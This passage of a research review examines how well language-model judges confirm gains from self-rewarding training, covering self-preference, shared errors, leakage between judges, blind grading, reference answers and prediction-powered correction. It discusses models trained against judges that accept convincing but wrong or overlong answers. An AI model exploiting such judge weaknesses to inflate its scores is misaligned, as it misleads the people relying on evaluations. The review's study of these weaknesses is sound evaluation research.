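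Judges recognized their students' answers at or below chance in most tests. But a small text classifier could tell with 82% accuracy which of three students had written an answer, so the students had picked up distinctive features. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to try to remove those features. For the GPT and Gemini pair, removing style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing formatting cut it to 9.8%, and changing only the wording cut it to 11.2%. Leakage was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on subjective ones, which are more like most of AlpacaEval.

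The experiment identifies a cause because Li and colleagues chose which model taught each student. However, the leakage score measures disagreement between two judges about each other's students, so errors that both judges share cancel out. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% with the Mistral students and 1.7% with the Qwen students. These scores could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both favoured the same features. If both favoured the same features, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o would be a poor choice of training judge and evaluation judge, even with a leakage score of zero.

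### Models that make the same mistakes

Counting common mistakes avoids this problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure with the same form as Cohen's kappa, but with a definition of chance agreement that takes accuracy into account. On multiple-choice questions with $k$ options, two independent models that give average probabilities $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ to the correct option would agree with probability

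$$p_e = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

The first term covers agreement on the correct option, and the second covers agreement on the same wrong option. If there are four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 70%, $p_e$ is 52%. If the models agree 76% of the time, their similarity is $(0.76-0.52)/(1-0.52)$, or 0.5. Subtracting $p_e$ keeps two accurate models from counting as similar merely because both are usually right.

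The researchers compared nine judges with 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84, partly because better models tend to be more similar to a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained.

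As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge ranked the less accurate model higher.

A judge will tend to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same answer itself. Two judges that make similar mistakes would therefore reward the same wrong answers, even if neither favours models related to it.

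Shared mistakes seem to become more common as models improve. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the adjustment for accuracy. If the trend continues, a stronger evaluation judge could make fewer errors than the one it replaces but share a larger fraction of them with the training judge.

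Question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that later training makes models more alike, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference labels. The researchers acknowledge that they showed only a correlation. Testing the cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

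### Self-preference, deserved and undeserved

A judge is most similar to the model it assesses when they are the same model. In self-rewarding training, the model writes all the candidate answers and judges them, so a general preference for its own writing over other models' cannot decide which answer wins. On AlpacaEval 2.0, however, GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own. Any preference for its own writing would lower the win rates of all the self-rewarding models, and those rates could rise if successive versions came to write more like GPT-4 Turbo.

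*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), an early study, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 disproportionately favoured their own summaries, and that the preference grew with a model's ability to recognize its own writing. With summaries, though, it is hard to tell whether a judge is unfairly favouring its own work or wrote the better summary.

Questions with known answers help to separate a judge's justified preference for its own answers from its mistaken preference for them. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. They focused on questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. On the mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6%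 of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because the model seldom answered incorrectly. Suppose the judge answers 100 questions and gets 96 right. If it always chooses its own answer when that answer is right, and 86% of the time when it is wrong, it chooses its own answer about 99 times, and 96 of those choices are correct. Its average reliability looks excellent, even though it rarely chooses the correct answer when its own is wrong. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced how often the judge chose its own wrong answers.

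A judge may wrongly choose its own answer for reasons unrelated to authorship. If it got a question wrong, it may be unable to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours its own writing, it should choose its own wrong answer more often than it chooses the substitute.

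Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this control. Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answer on mathematics 32.9% of the time, but this fell to −4.7 points when Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the rate for substitutes. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, the same subtraction reduced 62.0% to 19.3 points, so some real self-preference remained. Some also remained for several models on AlpacaEval, where other language models decided which answer was better. Those models could also share errors, which the control would not detect.

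Most apparent self-preference thus seems to come from the difficulty of telling plausible answers from correct ones. This reduces the concern about bias towards the judge's own text, but the problem for independent confirmation is just as serious, because a judge that accepts another model's wrong answer nearly as readily as its own would also accept a self-rewarding model's wrong answers.

Other study designs also give mixed results. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers to which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had given nearly equal scores. They measured how often each of 20 models chose its own answer whichever order the two appeared in, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when other models had written both. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed almost no preference.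 The results ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three DeepSeek models of the same size ranged from +0.226 to −0.097, so the direction of the bias can differ even among one company's models.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know who had made a choice. Telling a judge that a choice was its own raised the score, and attributing it to another lowered it, regardless of the real source. AlpacaEval does not label answers with their source, so this effect should not distort its scores.

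### What would show that human feedback is the cause

*Beyond the Surface* comes closest to testing where self-preference originates, because it compares pretrained models with their later-trained versions. The researchers measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave itself minus the win rate it received from a panel of three other language models. In one comparison on AlpacaEval, this was 25.6 percentage points for the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2 for its instruct version. Self-preference can therefore exist before preference training, and later training can reduce it. The pretrained model may also have been a poor judge that guessed more often, which Roytburg and colleagues' control would treat as uncertainty.

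Less self-preference does not imply less shared error. *Beyond the Surface* also reports that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. One explanation is that the models' preferences had become more similar, so each favoured its own answers less. In the notation above, the separate errors would shrink while the shared error grew. A judge could then look fairer while providing weaker confirmation.

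Human feedback remains a possible cause of the errors in Zhou's study. Zhou cites earlier research in which both people and preference models chose convincing answers over correct ones. If raters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma all did this, the three judges could have learned the same mistake from the raters' labels. But the difficulty of the task alone could produce the same results. Zhou never varied the preference data, and neither did the studies of leakage and similar mistakes. Li and colleagues changed the teacher, but its habits came from both pretraining and human feedback.

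An experiment could isolate the effect of shared labels by using two pretrained models from different companies as judges. In one condition, researchers would train both judges on the same human preference labels. In the other, they would train each judge on labels from a separate group of raters, and the two groups would have different tastes or instructions. The prompts and the number of labels would stay the same. In each condition, a third model would then train against one judge, and the researchers would measure how many more of its wrong answers the other judge accepted.

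If the second judge's acceptance rate rises by 12 points when the judges share their labels and by 9 points when they do not, the shared labels account for 3 of the 12 points. The other 9 could come from pretraining text, difficulty or preferences that both groups of raters held. Testing another pair of judges with no preference training would help separate the raters' preferences from the other two causes. Li and colleagues' results suggest keeping each company's model outputs out of the other judge's fine-tuning data as a precaution.

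## Evaluation without a preference-trained judge

Judges from different companies can make the same mistakes, so replacing GPT-4 with another chat model would only weakly confirm that self-rewarding models improve. Yuan and colleagues collected some evidence that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, by grading answers themselves and running tests with known answers. Other researchers have kept a language model as the judge but made it solve the problem first, given it a reference answer, or corrected its scores with a few human votes. Each approach needs a different contribution from people, and some still use preference-trained models.

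### The original judges have gone

Researchers who want to recheck the AlpacaEval results need a different judge anyway, because the original is no longer available. AlpacaEval 2.0 used gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, both to judge answers and to write the baseline answers. The model is still the default judge in *alpaca eval*, a documentation page for the EvalScope evaluation toolkit. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives its shutdown date as 26 March 2026. The list also included it in a later batch due for shutdown on 23 October, but a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* reported that it had already disappeared in March.

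Yuan and colleagues call their judge simply "GPT-4" for MT-Bench and the direct comparisons between versions of their model. OpenAI also shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026, and scheduled the June 2023 version, gpt-4-0613, to shut down on 23 October 2026. On 27 October, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched off old versions of GPT-4. By 18 November, gpt-4-0613 no longer appeared on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, so OpenAI has almost certainly shut it down too.

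A shutdown ends access to a model through the standard API. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model, so someone with such a contract may still be able to rerun the evaluation. Anyone else would need a new judge, whose scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

Researchers could choose that judge using the human annotations released by Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, but the choice would then again depend on human preference labels. The replacement might also become unavailable before long. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini to check its results, and OpenAI plans to shut down all three by 14 January 2027.

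### Blind grading by three authors

Yuan and colleagues did their own blind grading on 50 prompts, drawn at random from the 256 on which GPT-4 had compared the models. In their grading, as in GPT-4's, the advantage over the baseline grew with each version. The main text shows the win rates only in a chart.

Fifty prompts give an imprecise win rate. Near 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 7.1 \text{ points}$$

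so a 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points in each direction.

GPT-4's results suggest which differences such a sample could detect. GPT-4 judged $M_3$ better than the baseline on 62.5% of the 256 prompts and worse on 9.8%. For $M_2$ the figures were 49.2% and 14.5%, and $M_1$ was level with the baseline. If a tie counts as half a win, $M_1$ scored about 50%, $M_2$ about 67% and $M_3$ about 76%.

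If the human graders' preferences followed the same pattern, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 9 points with separate samples of 50 prompts. The 26-point rise from $M_1$ to $M_3$ would be clear, but the 9-point rise from $M_2$ to $M_3$ would be only one standard error. Samples of about 200 prompts would be needed to make that rise two standard errors. Grading all three versions on the same prompts probably reduced the standard error a little, because a prompt that suits one version tends to suit the others.

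The matching order is weak evidence by itself, because three equally good versions would match GPT-4's order by chance one time in six. A large gap between $M_1$ and $M_3$ would be much more convincing.

Using the paper's authors as graders causes a separate problem. With the models' names hidden, graders could still see the length of each answer, and on AlpacaEval $M_3$'s answers were more than twice as long as $M_1$'s. An author who knew about this trend could often have guessed which answer came from a late version. The authors had also written the instructions the models used to grade themselves, which gave points for comprehensive, engaging answers that show expert knowledge. Even a fair author might reward those qualities, because they were already the author's idea of a good answer. The training judge and the human graders could then share an error that had nothing to do with GPT-4.

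On the other hand, researchers may read long answers more carefully than crowd workers, and three votes reduce the effect of one person's mistake. The evidence would be much stronger if people outside the project graded answers to several hundred prompts.

### Tests with known answers

Exact-answer tests don't need a judge to decide which answer is better. The table gives the five results from the main part of Yuan and colleagues' paper. ARC Challenge consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, and Natural Questions contains questions with short factual answers.

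| Model | GSM8K | ARC Challenge | MMLU | HellaSwag | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 56.80 | 57.40 | 68.90 | 85.30 | 25.30 |
| Baseline | 50.72 | 55.97 | 69.76 | 85.17 | 34.35 |
| $M_1$ | 60.27 | 57.51 | 69.34 | 84.99 | 35.48 |
| $M_2$ | 59.29 | 54.51 | 69.31 | 84.27 | 33.07 |
| $M_3$ | 57.70 | 53.13 | 69.37 | 83.29 | 31.86 |

While the AlpacaEval win rate doubled between $M_1$ and $M_3$, four of these scores fell in both rounds and MMLU did not change. The drop on GSM8K amounts to about 34 questions if the researchers used the full test set of 1,319. That drop could be due to chance, since the difference between two separate samples of this size has a standard error of 1.9 points. Chance is a less likely explanation for four tests falling twice in a row, so there was probably a small but real decline.

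Yuan and colleagues expected little improvement here, because the Open Assistant prompts gave the models little practice in these skills. They compare the result to the "alignment tax" that OpenAI observed with InstructGPT, whose scores on some public benchmarks fell during RLHF. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding seed prompts from a wider range of datasets.

The contrast with the win rates shows that the loop did not make the models more capable at every kind of task, but GPT-4 may still have been right to prefer the later answers. A model can learn to give clearer and fuller advice without learning any more science, and the tests above would not measure that improvement.

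The average grade GPT-4 gave to answers on MT-Bench's mathematics, coding and reasoning questions rose slightly from $M_1$ to $M_3$, while accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell. But the MT-Bench grade covers only 30 questions and their follow-ups, most of which aren't mathematics. To find out whether GPT-4 was rewarding worse mathematics, researchers would need its verdicts and the correct answers for the same problems.

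GSM8K scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. $M_1$ scored 9.6 points higher than the baseline, although its training differed only in the added examples of judging. Those examples contain short written justifications, which may have encouraged the model to reason before answering. A fall of 2.6 points, much smaller than that gain, is therefore poor evidence that the models lost mathematical ability.

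Later work partly supports the explanation about prompts. When Zhou and colleagues trained models to make their own ratings more consistent, scores on MMLU and GSM8K hardly changed between iterations. Zhang and colleagues, who used mathematical prompts, raised accuracy over their self-rewarding rounds. Their 72B model came to solve problems in fewer but longer steps. It also did better with each round when it generated several possible next steps and used its own judgement to choose among them.

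The right prompts don't seem to be enough, however. In Zhou's self-play study, the model also practised on mathematics problems, but its accuracy stayed flat. Zhou's judge had none of the preparation that Zhang and colleagues gave theirs. This may explain the difference in results, but Zhou also suppressed the models' reasoning, and under that restriction even rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by only about 3 points.

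People chose the subjects for exact-answer tests, wrote the questions and recorded the answers. None of this requires a preference between two answers, so these tests are the best available evidence on the no-human-ceiling claim, but only for tasks that have an answer to record.

### Making the judge answer first

Even without an answer key, a language model judge can rely less on how convincing an answer looks. Zhou tried several ways of getting Qwen3-4B to reject wrong but persuasive solutions produced by self-play. When told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a sample of 128 questions. When Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, the acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the proposed answer throughout.

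The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B improved similarly, accepting only 3.5% of wrong answers when it had to answer first.

The size of the effect follows from a simple bound. A judge that works independently and accepts only matching answers will accept a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake itself. If it solves a share $s$ of the problems on which the other answer is wrong, then

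$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) \le 1 - s$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so a judge of equal ability that worked independently of the answers it was checking should accept at most about 7% of the wrong ones. The judge that Zhou told to recompute accepted ten times as many, so its calculation must have depended on the answer it was checking. Researchers can use this limit to detect such dependence if they know how well the judge solves the problems alone.

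Zhou also hid the other answer from the judge completely and accepted it only if it matched the judge's own solution. On the full test set, this method accepted 97% of correct answers. It accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before self-play and 1.0% afterwards. When the method supplied the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented a false gain, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

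Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. In the version of the experiment that trained a Gemma model, the judge that solved the problems itself could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could use up to 256. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary judge the same limit, although solving a problem does take more tokens than giving a verdict.

Answering first also helps only if the judge can do the task. Zhou had judges choose the most promising of 16 programs, then measured how far their pass rate for the chosen programs exceeded the share that worked. Answering first cut this overestimate from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

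This approach limits measured performance by the judge's ability rather than by human preference. If a model solved every problem and the judge solved 93% of them, the judge would pass at most 93% of the model's answers and mark the rest wrong. Qwen3-4B is itself a chat model that preference data may have shaped, but those preferences should have little effect on checking whether two numbers match. The bigger obstacle for self-rewarding models is that most AlpacaEval prompts have no single answer to match. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that a judge could commit to a set of criteria or a runnable test instead.

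### Giving the judge a reference answer

For open-ended prompts, researchers can give the judge a good answer to compare the responses against. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, using 11 open models as judges and five datasets of answer pairs that people had compared. GPT-4o wrote most of the reference answers. The researchers prompted the judge to check facts against the reference and to mark down material that goes beyond it. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

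The table shows how often the judges chose the same answer as people, on average over the five datasets and on one dataset designed to mislead judges.

| What the judge received | All five datasets | Misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt, no reference | 72.3% | 61.7% |
| Earlier prompt, after writing its own reference | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Earlier prompt, with a supplied reference | 74.0% | 66.3% |
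| Shi and colleagues' prompt, no reference | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| Shi and colleagues' prompt, with a supplied reference | 79.1% | 74.9% |

Agreement is 6.8 points higher with the best prompt than with the earlier one, but 1.4 of those points come from better instructions alone. With Shi and colleagues' own prompt, the reference adds 5.4 points. Giving the judge a reference without explaining how to use it adds much less.

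Having the judge write its own answer first nearly eliminated errors in Zhou's experiment, but here it raised average agreement by one point, less than the margin of error. The tasks probably explain the difference. If the judge's solution to a mathematics problem is 42 and the model's is 36, at least one of them is wrong. But two travel posts about Hawaii can share hardly a sentence and both be good, so the judge's own post gives it little reason to reject the model's.

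Human feedback enters this method through GPT-4o, a preference-trained model whose answers serve as the references, and through the human annotations that Shi and colleagues used to measure the judges' accuracy. References also raised the rate at which judges agreed with each other from 76.6% to 81.4% of comparisons. Shi and colleagues infer that references reduce arbitrary variation between judges, which is reasonable given that accuracy rose too. But if every judge relies on GPT-4o's answer, they will also share any error in it. Giving a training judge and an evaluation judge the same references would therefore make them agree more often even if neither became more accurate.

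References written by people would avoid this dependence on GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues report that high-quality human references even improve GPT-4o as a judge. People then write good example answers instead of choosing between a model's answers. A reference can still hold back a better model, because the judge may mark down an answer for a correct insight that the reference lacks.

Shi and colleagues also used the method to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on their own verdicts, with reference answers from DeepSeek-V3, another company's model. On average, these models scored 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than models that had judged themselves without references. The researchers call this "semi-self-improvement", which is fair given where the references came from. Both benchmarks use language models as judges, so the evidence for these gains has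 the same weakness as the original AlpacaEval results.

### Correcting a judge with a few human votes

Researchers can also keep a fallible judge and correct its score with prediction-powered inference, using human votes as the true labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues.

Yuan and colleagues collected the right kind of data for this. GPT-4 judged all 256 prompts and the authors graded 50 of them, so the other 206 have only GPT-4's verdict. The paper reports the two sets of results separately. As an invented example of combining them, suppose GPT-4 gives a model a 55% win rate on the 206 prompts. On the other 50, it awards the model 28 wins and the human graders award 25. GPT-4 has overestimated by 3 wins in 50, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected win rate is 49%.

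The corrected figure can be less precise than the human votes alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a variance that simplifies to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - (p-\theta)^2}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts that people have graded and $n$ the number with the judge's verdict alone. The true win rate according to people is $\theta$, the judge's expected win rate is $p$, and $d$ is the share of prompts on which the judge and the people disagree. Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.5 and that the judge recognizes 80% of the wins and 70% of the losses, which is close to the example. Then $p$ is 0.55, $d$ is 0.25 and the standard error is 7.8 points. The 50 human votes alone would give 7.1 points. The correction has removed GPT-4's bias, but it has added more noise than GPT-4's extra verdicts took away.

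The refined version of the method, PPI++, fixes this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight. The next table assumes a true win rate of 50% and a judge that recognizes wins and losses equally well. Its last two columns use the best possible weight.

| Judge's agreement with the graders | Standard error, full weight | Standard error, best weight | Human votes needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
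| 70% | 8.5 points | 6.6 points | 57 |
| 80% | 7.2 points | 6.0 points | 70 |
| 90% | 5.7 points | 4.9 points | 103 |

AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time. If GPT-4 did about as well on Yuan and colleagues' prompts, its 206 additional verdicts would be about as informative as seven more human votes, and it might have been simpler for the authors to grade seven more prompts themselves.

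The main benefit is therefore that the correction removes bias. If GPT-4 overrates long answers because the training judge did too, and the human graders don't, the overrating appears in the graded sample and the correction takes it out. This makes a corrected score much better independent confirmation than a raw one, as long as the researchers collect new votes for each version of the model and choose the graded prompts at random. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* notes, most of these methods assume that earlier votes don't influence which comparisons people see next, so researchers who send only the close cases to human graders need a method designed for that.

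Any mistake that the human graders share with the judge stays in the score, because it never shows up as a disagreement. Researchers could remove such mistakes by replacing the graders' votes with an answer key or a program's tests.
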